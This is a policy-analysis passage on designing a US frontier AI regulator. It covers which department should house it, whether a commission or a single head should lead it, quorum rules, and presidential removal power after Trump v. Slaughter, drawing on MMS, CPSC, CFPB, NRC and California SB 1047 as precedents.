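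In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore drilling, already had a poor reputation because the department's inspector general had reported in 2008 that its revenue staff accepted meals, trips and parties from oil companies. In May 2010 the inspector general described similar gifts at an MMS inspection office in Louisiana, most of them before 2007.

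Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced on 19 May 2010 that the department would break up the Minerals Management Service. By October 2011, separate bodies handled revenue, leasing and safety. The reasoning was that an agency responsible for both revenue and safety would go easy on safety, because the government earns royalties only if companies produce oil, and strict safety rules slow production.

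Carrigan's study of the Minerals Management Service (MMS) casts doubt on the explanation that the agency sacrificed safety for revenue collection. The revenue and offshore divisions worked in different places, hired people with different training and used computer systems that barely connected. Only a few senior officials dealt with both. If MMS had put revenue ahead of safety, it should have collected revenue well, but for most of the agency's life Congress and its auditors criticized its revenue collection and said little against its offshore regulation. Before the Deepwater Horizon spill, reformers wanted the two divisions to work more closely together.

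Critics also objected that MMS could fund part of its budget from oil leases. Carrigan points out that this money was rent on leases not yet producing. Approving production would have reduced the rent, so any incentive was to be strict. In any case, Congress fixed in advance how much MMS could keep.

The other possible conflict was between leasing the seabed and policing it. Staff with those two jobs worked closely together in one division, and Carrigan accepts that their goals could have clashed. But Carrigan attributes the division's emphasis on production mainly to presidents, Congress and public opinion. The study does not settle whether MMS neglected safety. Spills were historically low before 2010, but a few years with few spills are weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

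This part of Carrigan's argument is a weaker defence of combined agencies, because politicians who want more drilling can tell a combined agency to favour one of its lawful goals over another. Publicly asking a safety agency to neglect its only goal would be more awkward.

The Interior Department has now reversed much of the split. Its order of 10 July 2026, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, merges the leasing and safety bureaus again. The order cites duplicate executives, computer systems and support offices, and states that reviews of the disaster attributed it to companies' operational failures rather than the structure of MMS. The safety rules adopted since 2010 stay in force, and revenue collection remains separate to avoid conflicts of interest.

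Opponents of the merger read the history differently. *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, from the environmental group NRDC, cites an independent commission's finding that having leasing and safety in one agency created dangerous conflicts. Democrats in Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to examine the merger, and *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, notes that the administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%. It is too soon to know how the merger will affect safety.

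If Carrigan is right, Interior has kept apart the two functions that interfered with each other least and rejoined the two that were more likely to conflict. The reversal also shows that a split made without a statute can be easy to undo. One secretary created the offshore safety bureau by order and a later one abolished it the same way, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created by statute, has lasted more than fifty years.

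### The Commerce Department

The Commerce Department already houses the government's main civilian unit for testing frontier models. The department set it up within NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its latest name includes "Super Intelligence", in line with a White House campaign to replace "AI" with "SI" in official speech. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the homeland security secretary correcting a reporter on the term.

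An administration can rename or redefine a unit without its own statute whenever it likes, and this matters more than the name it chooses.

A regulator in Commerce would gain CAISI's testers, its agreements with developers and NIST's long experience with measurement. It would also be close to the officials who run export controls, which the government used against Anthropic's models in June. Setting it up there would be quicker and cheaper than almost anywhere else.

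But Commerce exists largely to help American business. In July 2026 its new National AI Center was working to connect AI companies with federal agencies that might buy from them (Smith, 2026, *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers*). The following month NIST (2026) announced that it had joined the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme to speed up science with AI. A regulator in Commerce would therefore be restraining companies that its colleagues were helping to find buyers.

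Thomas acknowledges that Commerce leans towards industry but would still build the regulator there, outside NIST. The new body would take over CAISI's testing of new models and its coordination with other agencies. CAISI would keep its work on standards, international cooperation and the capabilities of foreign rivals.

There is a good case for this division. Companies help NIST write voluntary standards partly because it is not a regulator and cannot punish them. They might become more guarded if its scientists could also block a product. But testers would lose daily contact with the people who study measurement, one of the weakest parts of AI testing.

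The House Science Committee took the opposite approach on 25 June, when it advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the center inside NIST, rename it again and give it $20 million a year, twice its present budget. It would allow, but not require, the Commerce secretary to study moving the center elsewhere in the department.

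The bill denies the center any regulatory power. It also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gives the center. This might encourage companies to be frank, but it would make the center a poor foundation for a regulator, because the regulator could not act on what the testers learned from companies.

Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed something closer to Thomas's plan in December 2024. Their *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have given Commerce 180 days to open an AI Safety Review Office under a Senate-confirmed under secretary with experience in national security. NIST, the Energy Department, the NSA and several other bodies would each have lent the office at least one employee for at least a year, a cheap way to bring outside expertise into Commerce. The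 bill died when that Congress ended about two weeks later. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would also use a Commerce office.

### The Energy Department

The Department of Energy's national laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers, thousands of staff with security clearances, and more knowledge of nuclear weapons than any other civilian department. If the main fear is that a model will help someone build a nuclear weapon, their staff can tell whether its answers are correct.

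In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give the Department of Energy 90 days after enactment to set up a testing programme for the most advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part before releasing such systems, or pay at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would then propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress, so the programme would also provide evidence for designing a later regulator.

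The Department of Energy could plausibly start tests in existing laboratories within ninety days, but regulation would take longer. The department writes efficiency standards for appliances, but it has little experience of inspecting technology companies or deciding whether they may sell a product. Thomas objects that it lacks a regulatory culture and would see every question in terms of energy.

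The Department of Energy also has its own reasons to want AI to advance quickly. It leads the Genesis Mission, works with frontier developers on it, and has offered federal land for data centres. The department inherited the development half of the Atomic Energy Commission, including the laboratories, after Congress decided that the people promoting a dangerous technology should not also regulate it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would combine the two roles again for AI. The laboratories could instead contribute their knowledge by testing models for a regulator outside the department, which would make the final decision.

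### The SEC and other existing regulators

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a proposal for an industry-funded AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to July press reports cited by Thomas. The SEC has more experience supervising private regulators than any other agency, and it knows how to write rules, examine firms and defend its decisions in court. But it lacks the staff to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and it is not set up to handle classified tests. It would have to hire or borrow nearly all its technical experts, so it would be slow to start despite being an established agency.

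A securities regulator has a competing mission, which is to protect investors and help companies raise money. A warning about a developer's new model would also be news to the developer's shareholders, so officials responsible for orderly markets might time it differently from officials whose only job was to prevent harm.

Thomas considers some other hosts and finds them no better. Treasury does little related technical work, and the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission have political baggage and established cultures that do not suit AI.

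### The intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies, unlike the SEC, have cleared staff, secure buildings and experts in breaking into computers. The NSA already decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the June executive order, so it could expand classified cyber testing at little extra cost.

The NSA's other work would create an unusual conflict of interest if it regulated AI. The agency defends American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that discovers unknown software flaws would threaten the networks it defends while helping it break into others. Officials might be tempted to keep such a model available, or to keep quiet about what it can do, for reasons unrelated to the developer's interests. Outsiders would struggle to detect this because law and custom keep the agency's work secret.

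Secrecy would also make it hard to regulate fairly. A company needs to know which rule it has broken and how to appeal, and the public needs a way to judge whether the rules work. Intelligence agencies have little practice holding public consultations or hearing appeals from companies. The statute that created the CIA denies it police, subpoena and law-enforcement powers, because Congress did not want a spy agency supervising Americans at home. Congress would have to reconsider that principle, or at least make a careful exception to it, before putting an intelligence agency in charge.

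### A new agency

A stand-alone agency is the only option that would start with no competing mission. But it would have to assemble offices, lawyers, clearances, secure computers and a personnel system from scratch, as well as find people who understand frontier models. Thomas calls it the cleanest slate but the hardest option to get through Congress, and expects it could take years to set up.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened in a hundred days, mainly because it took over a large regulatory staff already at work. An AI agency could absorb CAISI in the same way. That would give it a core of testers, but CAISI has a $10 million budget and no permanent director, and could supply very few of the inspectors and rule-writers the agency would need.

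Standing alone would not keep an agency focused either. Carrigan and Poole describe Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had to keep banks sound and also protect their customers. Under pressure from politicians and the press, it put so much effort into how banks treated customers that it neglected the banks' risk-taking before the 2008 financial crisis. Israel's bank supervisor had the same two tasks and faced similar pressure, but it saw keeping banks sound as its main job and resisted. A new AI agency could lose focus as the British one did if Congress also asked it to handle chatbot complaints, copyright and job losses, all of which would provoke more public anger than a classified test result.

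Congress could also create a standalone agency in stages. It could open an office in Commerce, outside NIST, with staff on loan from Energy and the NSA, and set a date in the statute for the office to become a separate agency. Testing could then continue while the new agency hired lawyers and found secure rooms. The date would have to be binding, since a Commerce secretary who could postpone the separation might do so indefinitely.

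## A commission or a single head

Once Congress has chosen where a frontier AI regulator will sit, it has to decide whether a single head or a commission will make the final decisions. A single head, such as a director or administrator, takes advice from staff and decides alone, while a commission's members vote. *Commission Quorums* (Bednar and Phillips, 2026) covers 76 federal commissions with three to 27 members. Well-known regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission have five seats, and the president picks one member as chair.

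### What each form is for

Congress began creating multi-member bodies outside the cabinet departments in the 1880s, hoping that experts who had to persuade one another would make sounder and less partisan decisions. Members usually serve fixed terms that end in different years. If five members serve five years each and one seat opens every year, a new president cannot appoint a majority until the third year unless someone leaves early. These staggered terms give companies steadier rules and commissioners time to learn the subject.

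Many commissions also have a party-balance rule, which typically limits any one party to a bare majority of the seats. Chris Piper's *Dismantling Independence* (2026), written for the Partnership for Public Service, counts 33 full-time federal boards and commissions, 23 of which have such a rule. Minority members lose party-line votes, but they can question the staff and publish a dissent. This could be especially useful in AI, where a commissioner with a security clearance could read classified test results and warn the public that colleagues had disregarded them, without revealing what the tests found.

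A commission also gives an industry more people to win over. A company that wants a favourable decision from a five-member commission needs three votes, and the commissioners may have different backgrounds and ambitions.

A single head can act on the day a bad test result arrives and is clearly responsible for a poor decision, whereas five commissioners can blame one another. Policy is also more likely to be consistent if one person sets it than if commissioners must negotiate a three-vote majority for every rule. Some defenders of commissions regard their slowness as a safeguard against rash government, but it is a safeguard only where doing nothing is the safer course, and with a dangerous model it may not be.

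### Resisting the industry and the president

*Insulating Agencies* (2010), by the legal scholar Rachel Barkow, deals with agencies under lopsided pressure, where a well-organised industry faces a scattered public. Frontier AI fits this description. Barkow sees some value in running such an agency as a commission, because a dissent can alert Congress and the public to a decision that deserves a closer look. But she argues that lawyers have concentrated on the traditional marks of independence and neglected features that would offset an industry's advantages, such as secure funding, limits on officials' jobs in the industry, and state authorities that can enforce the law if the federal agency will not.

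Barkow compared the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) with the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CPSC, which oversees toys, appliances and other household goods, had most of the traditional features, while the CFPB had a single director but was funded outside annual appropriations. Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, saw the new bureau as an unusual chance to test theories about agency structure in practice.

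The Supreme Court considered the same bureau's structure in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), though the justices' main concern was control by the president, not capture by industry. The law let the president dismiss the director only for cause, and the Court held that this was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that, apart from the presidency, the constitutional structure "scrupulously avoids concentrating power in the hands of any single individual" (quoted in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *SCOTUS Strikes Down Structure of CFPB's Director Position*). The director had no colleagues to persuade, and with a five-year term could outlast a president who had no say in the appointment.

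Justice Elena Kagan argued in a dissent quoted by Courthouse News that it is harder for a president to oversee, influence or remove five commissioners than a single agency head. Congress creates "hydra-headed agencies" for that reason, she wrote.

Kagan's point about numbers is sound, but it matters much less now that *Trump v. Slaughter* has ended most protection from dismissal. Dismissing three people attracts more attention than dismissing one but takes hardly any longer. According to the court's opinion in *Boyle v. Trump*, three of the CPSC's five members learned on 8 and 9 May 2025 that they had been dismissed, at least two of them by email from the White House personnel office. One of the three had a term running until October 2028.

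### Five judgments or one

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematical case for group decisions in 1785. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether a model is safe to release, and each of five commissioners gets such questions right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the chances of a correct majority are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
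- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to pick three and four members out of five, respectively. The chances add up to 0.837, so the commission is right about 84% of the time, 14 percentage points more often than any single member.

Real commissioners would not judge independently, because they would read the same staff summary of the same tests, many of which the developer would have run itself. Suppose this evidence is sound in 80% of cases and misleading in the other 20%, and each commissioner is right 85% of the time when it is sound and 10% when it is misleading. Each is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10), but they tend to be wrong in the same cases.

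| Number of members | Correct majority, judging independently | Correct majority, sharing the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% |

With shared evidence, the gain from five members falls from 14 points to 8, and even a commission of a hundred could not exceed 80%. Paying for tests that the developer did not run would improve decisions more than adding seats.

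The arithmetic also depends on commissioners knowing the subject. If each were right 40% of the time, a majority of five would be right 32% of the time. One head who was right 85% of the time would slightly outperform a majority of five commissioners who were each right 70% of the time. So few people understand frontier models that finding one excellent head may be easier than finding five good commissioners. A head can also ask several experts for separate written opinions. This provides much of the benefit of a group, although nothing stops the head from ignoring them.

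The same calculation applies to capture. If a company has a 30% chance of winning over each commissioner, and the chances are independent, it wins over a majority of five only 16% of the time. But if all five get most of their information from the same few developers, or hope to work for them later, their chances of being won over will rise together and the commission will offer less protection.

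Commissions also take time to agree. Suppose a single head could issue a testing rule in one month and a commission in four, and that new models make the rule obsolete after a year. The head's rule would be in force for 11 months and the commission's for 8. Multiplying by the chance that the rule is right gives an expected 7.7 months under a correct rule from the head (0.70 × 11) and 6.7 from the commission (0.84 × 8), even if its members judge independently. If the rule lasted ten years, the commission would do better, with about 97 months to the head's 83. These delays are invented, and the calculation treats a wrong rule as useless when it might be harmful. Still, commissions may not suit an industry that releases new models every few months, even though they suited railways.

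A slow commission costs a developer money if the statute bars the release of a model until the regulator approves it, but benefits the developer if the statute allows release unless the regulator objects. A two-to-two tie, which is possible whenever one of five seats is empty, would block a release under the first rule and allow it under the second.

### What studies have found

Few researchers have directly compared how well commissions and single heads perform. A simple comparison of Bush-era PART scores would be biased against commissions, because many commissions are regulators and regulatory programmes scored lower than research programmes. Selin found that the features that make decision makers independent, including multi-member boards, made no detectable difference to reported White House influence, which gives little support to the case for commissions.

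Roberta Romano's *Does Agency Structure Affect Agency Decisionmaking?* compared the CFPB with three commissions with similar missions: the CPSC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It found evidence that structure affects how agencies make decisions. But the CFPB, the only agency of the four with a single head, was also unusually independent in other ways, including its funding, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from having one director.

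There is better evidence that commissions work less collectively than the theory assumes. *The Inadvertent Creation of Strong-Chair Commissions* (Phillips, 2024) argues that chairs are the real policymakers, although Congress did not intend them to be. They run the agency from day to day, and their colleagues outvote them so rarely that it makes national news. If the chair decides what the staff investigate and what the other members see, five votes may contain little more information than one.

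The other commissioners also leave early. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) found that they are serving shorter periods than they used to, which weakens the protection that staggered terms provide, leaves the commission with less experience and makes dissents less valuable. They suggest giving these commissioners more control over programmes and the agenda, as well as pay that rewards long service. The problem would probably be severe at an AI commission, since a member who understood frontier models could earn far more at a developer.

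### Lost quorums

A commission can lose its legal power to act if it lacks a quorum, the number of members who must take part for a decision to count, traditionally a majority. Bednar and Phillips list fifteen commissions that lacked a quorum at some point between January and 7 October 2025. The immediate cause was a presidential dismissal in eight cases, a resignation in three and an expired term in three. The remaining commission had never had enough members.

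Four of the fifteen were major regulators, including the Federal Communications Commission and the National Labor Relations Board. Three had lacked a quorum since before President Trump returned to office, so dismissals are only part of the problem.

Without a quorum, most commissions cannot issue rules, bring enforcement cases or decide disputes. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and 3,800 cases piled up. It lost its quorum again in March 2025, while the administration was removing thousands of employees.

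The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a closer parallel to an AI regulator. It advises the Energy Department on safety at nuclear weapons sites. It lost its quorum in January 2025 when a member resigned. Its officials told congressional auditors that the technical staff would keep working, but that the board could not issue recommendations or hold hearings. After a year, it would be able to give only non-binding advice. An AI commission in the same position might keep testing models but have no power to act on the results.

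Single-headed agencies recover faster from a vacancy, because the Vacancies Act lets the president appoint an acting head but does not cover most commissioners. Presidents also take longer to nominate commissioners than single heads, and the Senate confirms a smaller share of commissioner nominees. But a president can use an acting head to avoid Senate confirmation.

Congress can write some protection against vacancies into a statute. It can let members stay until their successors take office, or base the quorum on filled seats only. It can also let a commission delegate some powers to its staff in advance, and the Supreme Court has suggested that such delegations survive the loss of a quorum. An AI statute could use such delegations to keep emergency powers usable when the commission lacks a quorum.

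Looser quorum rules, though, can let a single member run a commission. After Trump dismissed all but one member of the National Credit Union Administration's board, the agency announced that the remaining member was a quorum. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, whose quorum rules count only members in office, fell from five members to one in 2025 through resignations. Both agencies could go on working, but without the debate and dissent that are the main reasons for having a commission.

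### Three regulators compared

For most of its history, the CPSC worked much as Congress intended. Presidents of both parties kept opposition members on it, and vacancies were limited. Trump dismissed the three Democrats in May 2025, leaving two Republicans. Congress had dealt with earlier quorum losses by allowing two members to act for up to six months. Then one of the two Republicans resigned, and the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, ran the commission alone.

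Feldman's commission still functions. It has issued safety standards and reached settlements with companies that hid defects. According to Piper, it has also adopted a cost–benefit method that places less value on preventing children's deaths. Piper criticises the administration's dismissals, but the record of who sat on the commission is undisputed.

The party-balance rule did not prevent any of this, because it only limits each party to three seats. A commission with one Republican and four empty seats complies. Piper found nine commissions and boards with no opposition members. Since Trump's return, the Senate had confirmed twelve Republicans and no Democrats to party-balanced bodies. A drafter who wants opposition members on the commission would need more than a cap, perhaps a requirement that certain decisions get at least one vote from outside the president's party. But a president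 could then block those decisions by leaving the opposition seats empty.

The CFPB shows how quickly a single-headed agency can change direction. In February 2025 Trump made Russell Vought, the White House budget director, its acting head. The administration closed the building to staff and moved to lay off as many as 90% of them, according to AIER's *Appropriations, Ambition, and the Madisonian Constitution*. In July 2025 Congress nearly halved the bureau's budget but left its powers and duties unchanged (Zywicki 2025).

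Many of the bureau's opponents had long wanted to replace its director with a commission. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, now doubts that this would change much. It argues that since *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer rely on minority commissioners to keep an agency stable, and should instead spell out the agency's duties and limits in its statute. The experience of the two consumer agencies supports this, since the same president took control of both within months, even though one had five members and the other a single director.

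The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has fared better. Trump dismissed one of its five members in June 2025, but it is not on Bednar and Phillips's list of commissions without a quorum. Its members have also disagreed openly, which commissions are supposed to encourage. In February 2012 it voted four to one to license the first new American reactors in more than thirty years. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented because he wanted a binding commitment that the plant would apply the lessons of the Fukushima disaster.

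In 1979, the presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident recommended replacing the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with a single administrator. President Carter kept the five-member NRC but gave its chairman more power. Under the 1980 reorganisation, the chairman can exercise the NRC's powers alone in an emergency involving a particular plant, while the full commission makes policy and rules.

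This division could work for frontier AI. A chair could order a developer overnight to suspend a dangerous model, and the full commission could decide within a few weeks whether to continue the order. The statute would need to define an emergency narrowly, so that a chair couldn't treat every new model as one.

### California's Board of Frontier Models

California's legislature drafted an AI board in detail as part of SB 1047, a 2024 bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill originally proposed a single office. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes this office as a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology. The division would review developers' annual certifications, issue safety guidance and advise the attorney general on possible violations. Critics doubted that it would have the expertise to regulate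 such a fast-changing technology, according to Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments* (2024).

In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the division two further powers, to accredit auditors and to change the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law. The division could then influence both whom the law covered and how strictly it applied. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that it therefore put a five-member board in charge of the division, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community (developers who publish their models for others to use and modify). The committee hoped this mix would keep the division's work fair and unbiased.

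Two months later the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the division after complaints about "excessive institutional overhead", as Calvin recounts in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors. The state's Government Operations Agency took over the division's main tasks, and the board grew to nine members so that it would include more technical expertise. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), divided the seats like this:

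| Seats | Appointed by |
|---|---|
| One member from the open-source community and one from the AI industry | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| One expert each in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor, with Senate confirmation |
| Two academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Two members with no specified background | Senate Rules Committee |

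Members could have served for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever appointed them could have dismissed them at any time. The governor would have chosen a majority but could not have removed the four members chosen by the legislature. Splitting the power to dismiss gives a board some independence without any for-cause protection. Congress cannot copy this arrangement because, since *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), its leaders may not appoint officials who exercise executive power. The same limit would apply to the AI Safety Board that Senator Mark Warner has proposed.

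Members could not take instructions from anyone or have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The industry seat would have been hard to fill, because an employee of a frontier developer would normally hold its shares or at least depend on its salary. The member would probably have come from a smaller firm or have left the industry. The bill set no quorum, staggered terms or party balance.

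The board's main power was a veto. The Government Operations Agency would update the computing thresholds, auditing rules and safety guidance every year, starting by January 2027, and none of these could take effect until the board approved them. The board could not order a developer to do anything, and only the attorney general could sue one for breaking the safety rules. If the agency failed to adopt new thresholds in time, the original ones would stay in force, so a deadlocked board would have left developers with old thresholds rather than none.

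Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The July 2025 version of its successor, SB 53, had no board. It relied on the attorney general to receive incident reports, enforce the law and update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

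## Protection from dismissal after Trump v. Slaughter

Until June 2026, the members of many American commissions had for-cause removal protection, a legal rule that allowed the president to dismiss them only for stated reasons. These were usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and did not include disagreeing with the president.

Suppose the head of an AI regulator is about to find that a leading developer's new model is too dangerous to release, and the developer's chief executive is a friend of the president. If the president can dismiss the head at will, one call from the company to the White House may be enough to change the finding, and the head may soften it before anyone calls. A head with for-cause protection can publish the finding and expect to keep the job. Rebecca Slaughter, the federal trade commissioner whose dismissal led to the Supreme Court case,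 said in an interview reported in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies* that the dismissal threatened agency leaders' ability to work free of political considerations and corrupt attempts to influence policy.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint senior officials, but its only provision for removing them is impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a dismissed postmaster, the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss executive officers without the Senate's consent.

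Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the reasons the law required. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC mainly helped Congress and the courts, through "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" work, and exercised no executive power. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protection. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court refused to extend the exception to an agency with a single head.

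In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's two remaining Democrats, telling them that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. A district court followed *Humphrey's Executor* and ordered Slaughter's reinstatement. The Supreme Court suspended that order and then, on 29 June 2026, ruled 6–3 for the president.

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) starts from the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. One person cannot carry out every law, so officers do most of the work on the president's behalf. Roberts argued that because voters hold the president responsible for what these officers do, the president must be able to dismiss them. He found support in the debates of 1789, when the first Congress created the first departments and accepted that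 the president could remove their heads.

The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court. The majority held that all three are executive powers, struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. A frontier AI regulator that set testing rules, ordered repairs and sued for fines would have the same three powers, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will.

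Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, argued that the Constitution leaves the question to Congress and the president. More than a dozen presidents had worked with protected commissions. Sotomayor accepted that officials should answer to the president, but weighed this against stability and impartiality, which the Constitution also values. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC, since they chose its chair and could steer it through the budget.

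The majority did not define the limits of executive power or decide whether Congress can protect judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from dismissal. It also did not rule on "inferior officers", who work under officials the president appoints, or on ordinary civil servants. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the government to argue that the president's power extends to them too.

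### Could an AI regulator claim the Federal Reserve's exception?

On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve keep its protection. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to keep Cook in office while her lawsuit continued. The majority held that a governor must get notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it before dismissal. It also held that "cause" must mean unfitness for the job, because otherwise any alleged misstep could become a pretext for dismissal, and governors would keep that in mind when they voted.

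The majority used history to justify the exception for the Federal Reserve. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and private stockholders chose most or all of their directors. The founders feared that politicians would manipulate the currency. In the majority's view, the Federal Reserve continues this tradition.

The principle the Court took from the two banks concerns only monetary policy. An AI regulator's lawyers could argue that safety findings are like interest rates, because a president might gain from manipulating either before an election and leave the country to face the harm later. That comparison has some force, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that other agencies may have to point to a similar institution from the founding era.

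The steamboat law of 1838 may be the closest early parallel to AI regulation. Boilers kept exploding, so Congress had federal district judges appoint inspectors who had no financial interest in making steam engines. But the law came half a century after the founding, and inspectors of individual boats are a weak precedent for commissioners who write national rules.

Congress could also give an AI regulator the Federal Reserve's structure, with privately owned regional bodies and a budget that Congress does not control. The majority in *Cook* mentioned both features, but the regulator would still lack the Federal Reserve's connection to early banking.

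A new exception also seems unlikely to win enough votes. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, and an exception would probably need both of them as well as the three dissenters from *Slaughter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter*, sees "serious tension" between the two decisions. A drafter should therefore assume that an AI regulator will not qualify for an exception.

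### How quickly a president gains control

An example with dates illustrates the practical effect of *Slaughter*. Suppose an AI commission has five members with five-year terms, one term ends each 30 June, and no party may hold more than three seats. A president who takes office on 20 January 2029 inherits three members from the other party and two from the president's own. Assume that nobody leaves early and that the Senate confirms each new member on the day a seat opens.

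Under for-cause protection, seats open in June 2029, June 2030 and June 2031, so the president needs 29 months to appoint three members. The president's party may gain a majority sooner, because the president only has to replace one of the three opposing members. This takes five months if an opposing member's term ends first, but 29 months if the terms of the two friendly members end first.

Under *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss two of the three opponents on the first day without the Senate's involvement. The president's side then has a two-to-one majority, and the three remaining members are enough for a quorum of three.

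| | With for-cause protection | After *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|
| Majority from the president's party | 5 to 29 months | First day |
| Majority of the president's own appointees | 29 months | When the Senate has confirmed three |

The FTC had this three-to-two split in January 2025. Its Democratic chair resigned within weeks, as departing chairs customarily do, which left two members from each party. Trump had already nominated a Republican for the empty seat and would have had a majority once the Senate confirmed the nominee. The March dismissals gave him that majority slightly sooner, but their main effect was to remove everyone who might have dissented.

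A 29-month delay would span several generations of AI models. Developers and the public could rely on the same testing rules for longer, but a president elected to change bad rules would have to wait more than half a term to do so.

### Evidence on whether protection works

The best-known evidence for insulating officials from politicians comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least. Growth and unemployment were no worse in countries with more independent central banks.

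Independence may not have caused the lower inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a powerful financial sector opposed to inflation tend to get both low inflation and an independent central bank to maintain it. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) found that legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where how often the bank's governor changed was a better guide to inflation than the law.

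Even if independence does reduce inflation, the finding is weak evidence for making an AI regulator independent. Central banks pursue a target that everyone can check each month, so the public can tell when an independent governor is doing badly. Politicians are also tempted to err in a predictable direction, towards interest rates that are too low before an election, whereas a president might want an AI regulator to be too lenient with a friendly developer or too harsh with a hostile one. Finally, interest rates affect the whole economy, but most of an AI regulator's decisions would concern one of a few companies, each with a strong reason to court the officials involved.

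Studies of American regulators give less support to legal protection. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman (1991) tracked the output of seven agencies, some of them independent commissions, during the late Carter and early Reagan years. All seven responded to political pressure, and new appointments were the most effective form of it. Selin's survey comparison also found no detectable link between protected leaders and less White House influence. Neither study shows that protection is useless. A president has less control when he must wait for a vacancy than when he can create one, and the studies could not measure how many improper requests presidents never made because the official was hard to dismiss.

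Custom may have protected commissioners from dismissal as much as law did. Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that the statutes of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Election Commission contain no formal removal protection, yet both agencies generally operated as if it existed.

That custom has ended. Trump dismissed dozens of officials with statutory protection after January 2025, and members of at least eight agencies sued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). They included the three product safety commissioners and, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Democrats at agencies that protect people from discrimination and abuse at work.

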